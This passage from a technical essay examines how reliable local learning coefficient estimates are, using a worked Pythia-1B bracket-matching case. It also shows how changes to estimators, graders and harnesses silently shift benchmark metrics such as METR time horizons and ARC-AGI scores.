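Between epochs 40 and 100, the corrected variance rose in all five networks, but the uncorrected variance fell in all of them because the noise contribution dropped from about 621 to 331. Between epochs 1 and 40, the mean-based estimate rose steeply while the corrected variance fell, as we would expect if the slope was large early in training and then shrank.

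The 77.5% applies only to this set-up. The noise share at epoch 40 was 88.2% when the localization width was halved and 62.5% when it was quadrupled. The late rise was more robust, appearing in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width. But when Cai removed the part of the loss that came from the slope at the checkpoint, the average change at the main width went from +48 to −65, and only two of the five networks still showed a rise. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not as an LLC.

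The correction also takes a lot of computing. Cai used 512 evaluations of 64 images at each state, or 32,768 images. Evaluating all 60,000 training images once would have taken less than twice as much work and left no batch noise to correct. That is impossible for a language model, but a researcher could evaluate every state on the same large sample of text. This would also remove batch noise, although the estimate would then describe the loss on that sample.

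### Compressibility as an outside check

Both of these estimators depend on the same draws. The rounding test by Urdshals and colleagues provides evidence that doesn't depend on the sampler. They limited the weights to between −m and m and rounded them to an evenly spaced grid, choosing m to minimize the loss. They then found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. The near-linear relationship with the estimated LLC (R² of at least 0.98 over selected checkpoints) held for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

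This is useful evidence because rounding involves no chains, step sizes or temperatures. An estimator that returned mostly noise would be unlikely to match it. But the theory behind the comparison also predicts how steep the relationship should be. For a model with d parameters and a loss tolerance of ε, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

With ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 1. If the LLC of the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose by 500, each weight should need only about 0.00000007 more bits. Going from 30 grid intervals to 32 takes 0.09 more bits per weight. The estimates therefore can't explain the observed change in this way unless they are far too low, which Urdshals and colleagues suspect they are. The formula also leaves out a constant that depends on how steep the loss is and can matter a lot in a large model.

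A steeper loss could raise both measurements even if the true LLC stayed the same. If the loss is quadratic, rounding the weights to a grid with spacing Δ raises the loss by about Δ²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. The same sum largely determines the LLC estimate when most curvatures are below the sampler's cutoff.

### How much a shared trend explains

The choice of checkpoints may have made the fit look better. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable after that. They also left out the step 90,000 checkpoint for two of the smaller models, where their rounding method failed, and excluded some of the remaining points from the straight-line fits. There can be good reasons for each exclusion, but if they chose the range because its points looked straight, a high R² is partly a result of that choice.

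The shared upward trend alone could also produce an R² this high. For example, a straight line fitted to the numbers 1 to 10 and their square roots has an R² of 0.98. The LLC estimates rise smoothly with training in all but the smallest Pythia models, and Urdshals and colleagues note that the number of grid intervals follows much the same curve over training. On this evidence, the training step might predict compressibility about as well as the LLC does.

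*Bridging* shows how to test whether two measurements correlate mainly because both change gradually over training. At 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, it compared an SGLD-based measurement of each component with how well a probe could read the model's position within nested brackets. The median correlation was 0.75. It fell to 0.60 after removing a steady trend over training, and to 0.05 when comparing only changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so nearly all of the association came from gradual changes over many checkpoints.

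The same test on compressibility would need precise estimates, because changes between neighbouring checkpoints are small. If random error accounts for half the variance of the changes in each series, even a perfect relationship will show a correlation of only 0.5. Longer chains, or checkpoints further apart, would make a low correlation easier to interpret.

Cases where the two curves stop rising together are especially informative. The three smallest Pythia models are good candidates because their LLC estimates don't rise smoothly. The 6.9-billion-parameter model is another case under a different compression method, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Its compressibility by this method levelled off late in training while its estimated LLC kept rising. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that their loss tolerance may have been too low for this model. They also got worse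 straight-line fits with a cruder form of rounding that set m to the largest weight.

All of these comparisons follow one model through training with fixed settings. To test whether LLC estimates are comparable between model sizes, a researcher would have to plot several sizes together and check whether models with similar compressibility per weight also have similar estimates per parameter. Step size and chain length differed between the Pythia models, so a mismatch could come from the sampler as well as the models.

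## A worked case: sampling the weights of Pythia-1B

In November 2026, Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun published *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The paper includes many LLC estimates that went wrong and the measurements that exposed the problem. Ji, Wang and Sun wanted to know whether the parts of a language model that contribute most to its performance on a task are also the parts whose weights the loss constrains most tightly. They therefore needed a task for which they could identify the contributing parts without using the LLC.

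### Closing brackets

The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] (", and must predict the type of each closing bracket. The right answer always matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A simple algorithm finds it with a stack, a list that grows with each opening bracket and shrinks with each closing one. Researchers can therefore calculate the correct depth, bracket type and distance to the matching opening bracket at every position. The main batch has 128 strings of 128 tokens, with four types of bracket and 5,475 closing brackets to predict.

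Pythia-1B is only fairly good at predicting closing brackets. After training, its top prediction is correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a feed-forward block), which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, from the untrained weights to step 143,000.

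To find the circuit, Ji, Wang and Sun zeroed each component's output in turn (zero-ablation). They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until it regained 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. They then used probes and attention patterns to assign roles to 26 components. These components work in five stages, which encode the token, update the stack, look up the required type, turn it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To test this account on new strings, they deleted the 24 directions that represent the stack from the components that write them. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

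This gives an outside reference for which components matter, though not for the value of anyone's LLC.

### The sampler's settings

They ran plain SGLD on every component, every layer and the full model, at every checkpoint and for two versions of the task, for a total of 49,588 estimates. They calibrated the settings on attention heads at step 2,000 and scaled them by hand for anything larger. Every run used an inverse temperature nβ of 1.77, batches of eight strings and two chains. The last column of the table is calculated as √(step size × updates).

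| What the sampler moves | Step size | Localization γ | Updates | Expected movement per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.000025 | 0.012 | 160 | 0.063 |
| One MLP | 0.000015 | 0.025 | 160 | 0.049 |
| One layer | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 180 | 0.042 |
| Full model | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 210 | 0.032 |

The γ for heads wasn't unusual, since it is close to the 0.01 used in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. But that paper paired 0.01 with an nβ of 30, after raising nβ as far as its constraints allowed. The standard rule, n/log n, gives an nβ of 636 for 5,475 scored positions. At an nβ of 1.77, the loss has very little effect on where the chain goes.

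The hand scaling also reduced the step size too little. The full model has about a billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as the roughly 2.1 million in a head, but its step size was only five times smaller. By the arithmetic in the table, the full model moves about 11 times as far in total as a single head.

### How far the weights moved

Each update adds noise with a variance of 0.000025 to every weight in a head. After 160 updates, a weight that nothing holds back will typically have moved

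√(160 × 0.000025) ≈ 0.063

Localization hardly changes this, because it closes only about 0.002% of the gap to the trained value over the whole run. Even if the chain ran forever, localization would let a weight in a flat direction wander about 9 units from its trained value, since 1/√0.012 is 9.1.

A movement of 0.063 is large for these weights, whose typical size is around 0.02. Across all components and checkpoints, the median predicted movement is 2.59 times the typical weight in the same matrix. Ji, Wang and Sun then measured the movement directly in 24 conditions, covering five components and the full model at four checkpoints. The median measured movement was 4.76 times the typical weight. It was higher than predicted probably because half of the conditions come from steps 0 and 2,000, when the weights were smaller. The loss gradient can't account for the difference, since at each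 update it was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise.

When every weight has changed by several times its own size, little of the trained model is left. At the final checkpoint, sampling the full model raised its average loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the roughly 10.8 that uniform guessing would give. A second run with identical random numbers but no gradient term gave a loss of 11.59. The gradient therefore measurably lowered the loss, but it was far too weak to keep the chain near the trained model.

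The effect of averaging fewer draws points to the same problem. The sweep averaged the loss over all the updates, including the burn-in, whereas Lau and colleagues averaged only the last 10%. Using only the final 60 draws barely changed the ranking of components (median correlation 0.994) but multiplied the typical estimate (excluding values below 0.1) by 1.89. If the weights were diffusing freely and the loss were quadratic, the loss would rise in proportion to the number of updates, and the factor would be about 1.6. The larger factor suggests that the loss was rising faster than a quadratic loss would, as it might once the weights had moved far from their trained values.

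### The library's settings and strong localization

The fault might have been only in these settings, so Ji, Wang and Sun reran the 24 conditions with settings from *DevInterp*, the reference library for this kind of estimate (γ = 100 and nβ = 636). They also tried nβ = 1,700, and they used two step sizes with each value of nβ. To judge the results, they defined a region in which the model's predictions stay close to the trained model's.

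| Settings | Movement relative to typical weight | Chains ending inside the region | Full-model loss (1.38 when trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Library, nβ = 636, step 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Library, nβ = 636, step 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Library, nβ = 1,700, step 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| Library, nβ = 1,700, step 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
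| Strong localization, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The movement under the library's settings is almost exactly what a flat loss would produce. By the formula given earlier for flat directions, raising the step size tenfold should increase the movement by a factor of 2.32, which matches the measured ratio of 6.88 to 2.96. Longer chains would make the problem worse, because with γ = 100 a weight in a flat direction eventually spreads to about 0.1 from its trained value, nearly eight times the size of a typical weight in these conditions.

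The higher nβ also caused a new failure, because Pythia-1B was trained on general text and its weights aren't at a minimum of the loss on bracket strings. With the gradient about 100 times stronger, the chains moved downhill and in effect fine-tuned the model on the batch. The average loss often fell below its starting value, and the estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. At the larger step size, the chains for the MLPs and the full model diverged.

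Stronger localization keeps the chain close to the trained weights but removes the influence of the loss. Holding typical movement to 5% of the weight size requires a γ of about 700,000. By the quadratic formula given earlier, a direction then counts fully only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), which is about 400,000 at the sweep's nβ and 1,100 at the library's. In directions with curvature far below that cutoff, the draws follow only the localization term, which is a Gaussian prior centered on the trained weights. Adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights would give the same draws in those directions without running a chain.

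### Why the faulty estimates looked meaningful

All 49,588 estimates were finite, and they tracked a measurable change in the model. At each checkpoint, Ji, Wang and Sun trained a probe on the model's second-layer activations to predict the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. On strings with four bracket types, the probe's R² rose from 0.23 before the model was trained to 0.59 at the end of training. The table gives the median correlation, over the 144 components, between this rise and several measurements of each component.

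| Measurement | Over training | After removing a steady trend | Between neighbouring checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD estimate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fisher information | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of zero-ablation | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Anyone choosing a metric using only the first two columns would have picked the broken one. Only the last column, where every measurement is near zero, gives a reason to doubt that choice.

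If sampling the full model damages every checkpoint so badly that the loss always ends up around 10, the estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between 10 and the trained loss. The estimate then rises whenever the trained loss falls, whatever the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Consistent with this explanation, the full-model estimates had a correlation of −0.99 with the trained loss.

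The results for single components are harder to explain. Their correlation with the probe was still about 0.60 after removing the effects of both the trend and the trained loss. Part of this correlation came from weight size, because the sampler adds the same absolute noise at every checkpoint and so disturbs a component more, in relative terms, when its weights are small. Controlling for weight size as well lowered the correlation to 0.46 on strings with four bracket types and 0.24 on strings with two.

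The remainder seems to reflect how much faster than quadratically the loss rises when the weights move far. Ji, Wang and Sun measured this separately and found a partial correlation of 0.50 with the SGLD estimates over training. It is a real property of the model, but it changes in nearly the same way in every component and is little help in identifying what any one of them does.

The estimates also looked reliable. At the 12 checkpoints with data on both bracket strings and natural text containing brackets, they ranked components similarly on the two (a median correlation of 0.89), while zero-ablation effects agreed much less well (0.35). But a measurement that depends heavily on the size of the weights would also give similar rankings on both, because the weights are the same whatever text the model reads.

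They even pointed to a real part of the circuit. All eight first-layer heads ranked among the top 23 components, and zeroing them together halved the model's preference for the correct bracket. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that a valid LLC estimator had found part of the circuit.

### Bounded draws and exact acceptance

Ji, Wang and Sun began the repair by redefining the loss. They replaced the error on the correct bracket with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the trained model's. The divergence is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum and no estimate can fall below zero. But the estimate now measures a different quantity, which is how sensitive the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, are to changes in its weights.

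They measured movement relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, and set limits on it before comparing anything across training. A draw counts as inside the region only if the KL divergence is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points and no matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its weights. The limits on predictions apply to closing brackets and to the text as a whole. These limits must also hold at a half and a quarter of the displacement, which guards against counting a draw that leaves the region and re-enters it.

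For measurements over training, they replaced the chains with draws along 128 random directions. They moved the model's weights both ways along each direction, discarded draws outside the region, and weighted the rest by exp(−τK), where K is the KL divergence and τ is the inverse temperature. When the noise was 2.5% of the typical model weight, all 256 draws stayed inside the region for 99.96% of the combinations of component and checkpoint. This fell to 88.5% at 10% noise and 52% at 20%. The reweighting is reliable only if the factors exp(−τK) don't differ too much between draws, and 55% of the combinations of component, checkpoint, noise size and temperature passed the test for this.

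Sampling at the final checkpoint used a Metropolis sampler, with a Gaussian prior of 10% of the typical weight, rather than the region's limits, to keep displacements from the trained weights small. The sampler proposes a new displacement by shrinking the current one to about 44% and adding fresh noise, then computes K on the whole batch. It accepts the proposal if K falls, or with probability exp(−τ × the rise) if K rises, and otherwise keeps the current displacement. This rule makes the chain's long-run distribution exactly the intended one for any proposal size, so there is no step-size bias to tune away. When the share of fresh noise in each proposal was reduced, the estimates for 18 components on both kinds of text stayed within sampling error.

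Four chains started from independent draws from the prior rather than from the trained weights, which makes agreement between them more informative. Each estimate had to meet the R̂ and effective-sample-size thresholds given earlier. Chains that fell short ran longer with the same random seeds, so nobody could discard an unwelcome result and start again. All 288 estimates passed, covering 144 components on two kinds of text.

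### What the repaired estimates matched

The repaired estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997 on bracket strings. The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures of K over all directions. The quadratic formula predicts this agreement. τ is 1,000 and the prior's width r is 0.1, so τr² is 10. When τr² times a direction's curvature is small, that direction contributes τr²/2, or five, times its curvature, so the whole estimate is close to five times the trace. For the eight first-layer heads, traces measured on a different batch of strings predict a total of 4.12, and the chains gave 4.14.

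The repaired chains are therefore still close to the prior, as the strongly localized SGLD chains were, but their draws demonstrably come from the right distribution and the effect of the loss is large enough to measure. The baseline comparison doesn't favour sampling, because the Fisher trace gave the same ranking with 32 curvature measurements per component, compared with about 3,000 full-batch evaluations for the chains.

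The absolute values still depend on the settings. Doubling τ nearly doubled the typical estimate, and halving r cut it to a quarter, with no plateau in between. The components' ranks barely changed, with correlations of 0.975 or more, so these estimates can be used to rank components but not to set a threshold.

Agreement with the circuit was moderate. On bracket strings, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of zero-ablation (0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs). On natural text the correlation was 0.16, about two standard errors from zero, and among heads it was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, and nobody had identified the circuit there. The match with the Fisher trace was just as close on natural text (0.999), so a faulty sampler is an unlikely cause. The mismatch also appeared when a component's output was reduced by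 only 1%, so it doesn't come from removing the component entirely. Ablation changes the output in one direction, while the estimate averages over every direction in which the weights can move.

The choice between relative and absolute noise had a larger effect than any sampler setting. When Ji, Wang and Sun gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, 0.001, the correlation with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on bracket strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. Adopting absolute noise because it gives the better result would turn ablation from an outside check into a tuning target. They kept relative noise as their main measurement and reported absolute noise as a control.

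Over training, changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablation. Most of this correlation was common to the whole model, since pairing each component's trace with the median ablation curve for all components, instead of its own curve, still gave 0.50. The trace didn't track the bracket-distance probe between checkpoints (0.01), so the repaired measurement did not reproduce the association that had made the original sweep look promising.

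Ji, Wang and Sun also calculated the estimate directly from the curvatures at a much higher τr² of one million. At this setting, it behaves more like a count of constrained directions and is conceptually closer to the LLC. Between neighbouring checkpoints, it tracked ablation fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). They attribute this to circuit components growing in importance along directions that the loss already constrains, which raises the sum of the curvatures but not the count.

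### Other samplers and other losses

The LLC may still contain more than the Fisher information. A direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ adds to the LLC but not to the Fisher trace. Detecting such directions takes very high inverse temperatures, and when Ji, Wang and Sun sampled at a τ of 100,000 or more, many of the chains failed the screening. The near-identity holds at the temperatures where they could sample reliably. The study also covers only one model and one artificial task.

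This case doesn't show that earlier estimates on Pythia models were wrong either. Urdshals and colleagues sampled whole models with a preconditioned sampler and a different γ and nβ. They also used the loss on the Pile, Pythia's training data, where the slope that produced negative estimates on bracket strings should be smaller. *From Global to Local* found that preconditioned sampling was steadier than plain SGLD on the attention heads of a small transformer, and that its failures were easier to notice.

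It is still worth checking whether their sampler moved the weights too far. With plain SGLD, their settings for the 1-billion-parameter model would move a weight in a flat direction by about 0.044, roughly twice the typical weight. Their sampler was preconditioned, so the actual distances could be larger or smaller. The link they found between LLC estimates and compressibility doesn't rule out excessive movement, because the bracket sweep also tracked something real while its weights were far outside the region. Running the preconditioned sampler on the same 24 conditions, once with the bracket loss and once with the Pile loss, would separate the effect of the sampler from that of the loss.

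## Keeping results comparable when the estimator changes

When Ji, Wang and Sun repaired their sampler, they changed both the estimator and the quantity it measured, so they couldn't add the new estimates to the old series. Because they explained this, readers are unlikely to mix the two. An unnoticed change is more dangerous because it can cause *silent drift*, a change in a metric's readings that comes from its estimator or settings but is mistaken for a change in the models.

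### Where silent drift comes from

| What changes | How it can look like a change in the models |
|---|---|
| Defaults or library version | An update alters the localization strength for everyone who never set it |
| Averaging window | In Pythia-1B, averaging only the final draws nearly doubled the typical estimate |
| Grader or test harness | A stricter answer checker fails answers that the old one accepted |
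| Fitting method | A new curve gives a different estimate from the same passes and failures |
| Task set | The new tasks suit some models better than the old ones did |
| Only the models | The estimator stays the same, but its error grows with model size or ability |

The last cause, estimator bias that varies with model size, is the hardest to prevent because freezing the code doesn't help. If an estimator's results are 5% too high on small models and 25% too high on large ones, it overstates the large-to-small ratio by 19%.

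An early example of drift between software libraries comes from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score for image generators. FID runs real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the statistics of the two sets of activations. The classifier takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so researchers must first shrink larger ones. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2022), Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed that popular libraries shrink images differently, even when their functions have the same name, and that this changes the FID.

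When shrinking an image, a correct resizing function averages all the old pixels that each new pixel replaces, but several common functions use a fixed number of neighbours. If an image shrinks from 1,024 pixels across to 299, each new pixel replaces about 12 old ones, but a faulty bilinear function uses only four. Two groups using different functions could therefore report different FIDs for the same generator. This counts as silent drift because researchers had compared FIDs across papers for years before the problem became known.

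### METR's new task set

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, publishes a metric called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR gives each model a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) announced a new version, TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the open-source framework Inspect. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these seven.

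| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Multiplying by a single factor can't convert the old series into the new one, because the estimates fell for the two oldest models and rose for the rest. This makes progress look faster. Opus 4.5's horizon is 54 times that of GPT-4 0314 in the old series and 91 times in the new one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means the growth rate is about 26% higher. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time.

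The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. However, both trends use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't remeasure, so this stability is less reassuring than it seems.

METR also points out that most new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide because they allow for a completely different set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same. A large shift caused by the estimator could easily fit inside them.

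To test the change of software more carefully, METR ran the same models on the same tasks under both systems and compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, even though the confidence intervals for their horizons overlapped heavily. After further runs on the new tasks, METR had results for three models under all four combinations of task set and software. The table lists their horizons in minutes.

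| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowers o3's estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raises it by 3 on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raises the estimate by 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect, so the tasks account for most of the difference. With only the first and last columns, METR would know that o3's estimate rose by 25 minutes but not why.

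METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which means the target quantity changed along with the estimator. It announced all of this and published both sets of numbers, so the switch to TH1.1 isn't silent drift.

### A mistake in METR's curve

The same metric did once drift unnoticed. Until March 2026, METR's code included a penalty that made the fitted curves too flat. METR (2026) calls this a mistake and says that fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

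METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose the data for a strong model fix its success rate at 80% on two-hour tasks but contain little about longer ones. With β = 1, the curve crosses 50% at 8 hours. Flattening it to β = 0.9 moves the crossing to 9.3 hours. For a weak model, the data might instead fix the success rate at 20% on eight-minute tasks. The same flattening then lowers its horizon from 2 minutes to 1.7.

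METR found that the penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so part of the apparent growth between them came from the curve. This did not require a change to the code, because the error changed as the models improved.

METR made the correction on 3 March, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval reflects which tasks happened to be in the test. A 20% error is small compared with it, but the penalty pushed every strong model's estimate in the same direction, so adding more strong models wouldn't have averaged the error out.

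METR also tried other reasonable curves on Opus 4.6 and got 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and without those failures it became steeper. A future model that made fewer careless mistakes could get a lower reading for the same reason.

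A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than the other curves METR compared. Fithian (2026) proposes a larger change in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropping the current method's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new fit predicts left-out results better, but adopting it would mean starting another series.

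Growth rates are less sensitive to such changes than individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, none of these variations changed the tasks, and the estimated post-2023 doubling time fell by a fifth when METR switched to a new task set.

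### Harnesses and graders

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

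| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

Even for a single model, adding a fixed number of points doesn't convert one score into the other. The adapter scores are also too close to 100% to show the effect of reasoning effort, which changes the score by 24 points under the Standard harness.

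Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% under the Standard harness. Between the two versions, the best score rose by 7.6 points under the Standard harness and by 0.1 points with the adapter. Comparing the older model's Standard score with the newer model's adapter score would show a gain of 37.3 points.

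ARC Prize labels both scores, so this isn't silent drift, but it can become silent drift when someone repeats a score without its label. The harnesses also measure different quantities, so neither score is a faulty version of the other. One measures what a model can do with notes it writes for itself, and the other measures what it can do with the memory features its developer provides.

OpenAI's adapted setup became an issue in July 2026, when the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are retained reasoning and compaction. They raised the score to 38.3%, which The Decoder compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI hadn't used the official harness, so the two numbers don't show which model is better. François Chollet, who devised the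 ARC-AGI tests, accepted that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Constantin (2026) credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so a quoted result needs both a date and a harness name.

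CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Problems with both its agent software and its grader affected its scores. In late 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's own agent software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After correcting grading mistakes, such as the rejection of 96.12 for having too few decimal places, the team put the score at 95%.

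The switch to Claude Code was public, but the grading faults became known only later. A fault like this barely lowers a weak model's score, because the model would fail most of the affected tasks anyway. But it limits how high a strong model can score, so progress seems to stall when only the grader is holding the score down.

OpenAI looked for a problem because its score seemed too low. Developers have less reason to investigate a score that seems too high, so faults that inflate scores may last longer. METR's correction is a counterexample, since it lowered the most impressive results.

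### Preparing for the next change

Before changing an estimator, the team should save a runnable copy of the current version, including the code, library versions, evaluation data, averaging window, grader and every setting, even unchanged defaults. If the grader is a language model, the team needs a fixed copy of it, because a company can update or withdraw a model it provides online.

The team also needs *anchor models*, which it keeps and remeasures whenever the estimator changes. They should cover the full range of sizes or abilities, and the team should have their weights. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It ran GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks under Vivaria because their developers retired them before METR finished moving to Inspect.

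For the LLC, the Pythia models make good anchors because anyone can download their weights and checkpoints. But they can only show how much two estimators' results differ, so the anchors should also include deep linear networks, which can show which estimator is more accurate.

*Bridging runs* measure the anchor models with both the old and the new estimator. They should change one thing at a time, as METR did when changing its tasks and software, and repeat each measurement enough times to estimate the noise. Using the same data and random seeds for both estimators removes some of that noise from the difference between their results.

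Before looking at the results, the team decides how much disagreement between the old and new estimators it can tolerate. This limit depends on the smallest difference between models that anyone plans to interpret. The confidence interval for the difference between the estimators should lie entirely within the limit. Failing to find a statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a few noisy runs will rarely detect one even if it exists.

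After switching estimators, the team recomputes its old results wherever it can. This is easy if it has kept the raw output. METR could correct its curves by refitting saved passes and failures, without rerunning any models. Someone who has saved the loss at every step of an SGLD chain can change the burn-in later, but changing the step size would require a new chain.

Finally, the team publishes both series, each with its own version name. METR still shows its old and new horizons, along with dated updates. But it corrected the curve without changing the name TH1.1, so two different horizons for Opus 4.6, one from February and one from late March, can both be labeled TH1.1.

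### A bridging example with five anchors

In this invented example, a team estimates the LLC of five anchor models with its current estimator and with two possible replacements, X and Y. Each difference from the current estimator has a standard error of 3. The team decided in advance to accept a replacement as a continuation of the old series if, after one constant was subtracted from all its estimates, they matched the current estimator's to within 10 on every anchor.

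| Parameters | Current | X | Difference | Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 120 | 142 | 22 | 126 | 6 |
| 300 million | 150 | 167 | 17 | 161 | 11 |
| 1 billion | 185 | 206 | 21 | 202 | 17 |
| 3 billion | 230 | 248 | 18 | 256 | 26 |
| 10 billion | 270 | 292 | 22 | 306 | 36 |

X reads 20 higher than the old estimator on average. Subtracting 20 leaves disagreements of at most 3, about what noise alone would produce, and they show no trend with model size. Every anchor stays within the limit even after allowing two standard errors either way. The team can subtract 20 from new readings to continue the old series, or add 20 to old readings to join the new one. A threshold of 250 on the old scale becomes 270 on the new one.

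Y's average difference is 19.2, almost the same. But after subtracting 19.2, Y's estimate is still 13 too low for the smallest model and 17 too high for the largest. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the estimated LLC rises by 180 from the smallest model to the largest under Y, compared with 150 under the current estimator. Multiplying by a constant doesn't work either, since the ratio between the two estimates grows from 1.05 to 1.13.

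The team could try a correction that depends on size. A straight line that adds 7.5 for each roughly threefold increase in parameters comes within 3 of all five differences, and so does a curve that starts at 7 and grows by half with each such increase. But for a model with 100 billion parameters, the line predicts a difference of 49 and the curve predicts 80. The team can't tell from the anchors which is right, or whether either pattern continues beyond 10 billion parameters.

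Even within the measured range, a correction that depends on size makes Y reproduce the current estimator's trend with size, and that trend may be the wrong one. To learn how the LLC changes with scale, the team has to use anchors with known values to find out which estimator is more accurate, then remeasure the old models with it. For models it can no longer run, the team should leave a gap between the series.

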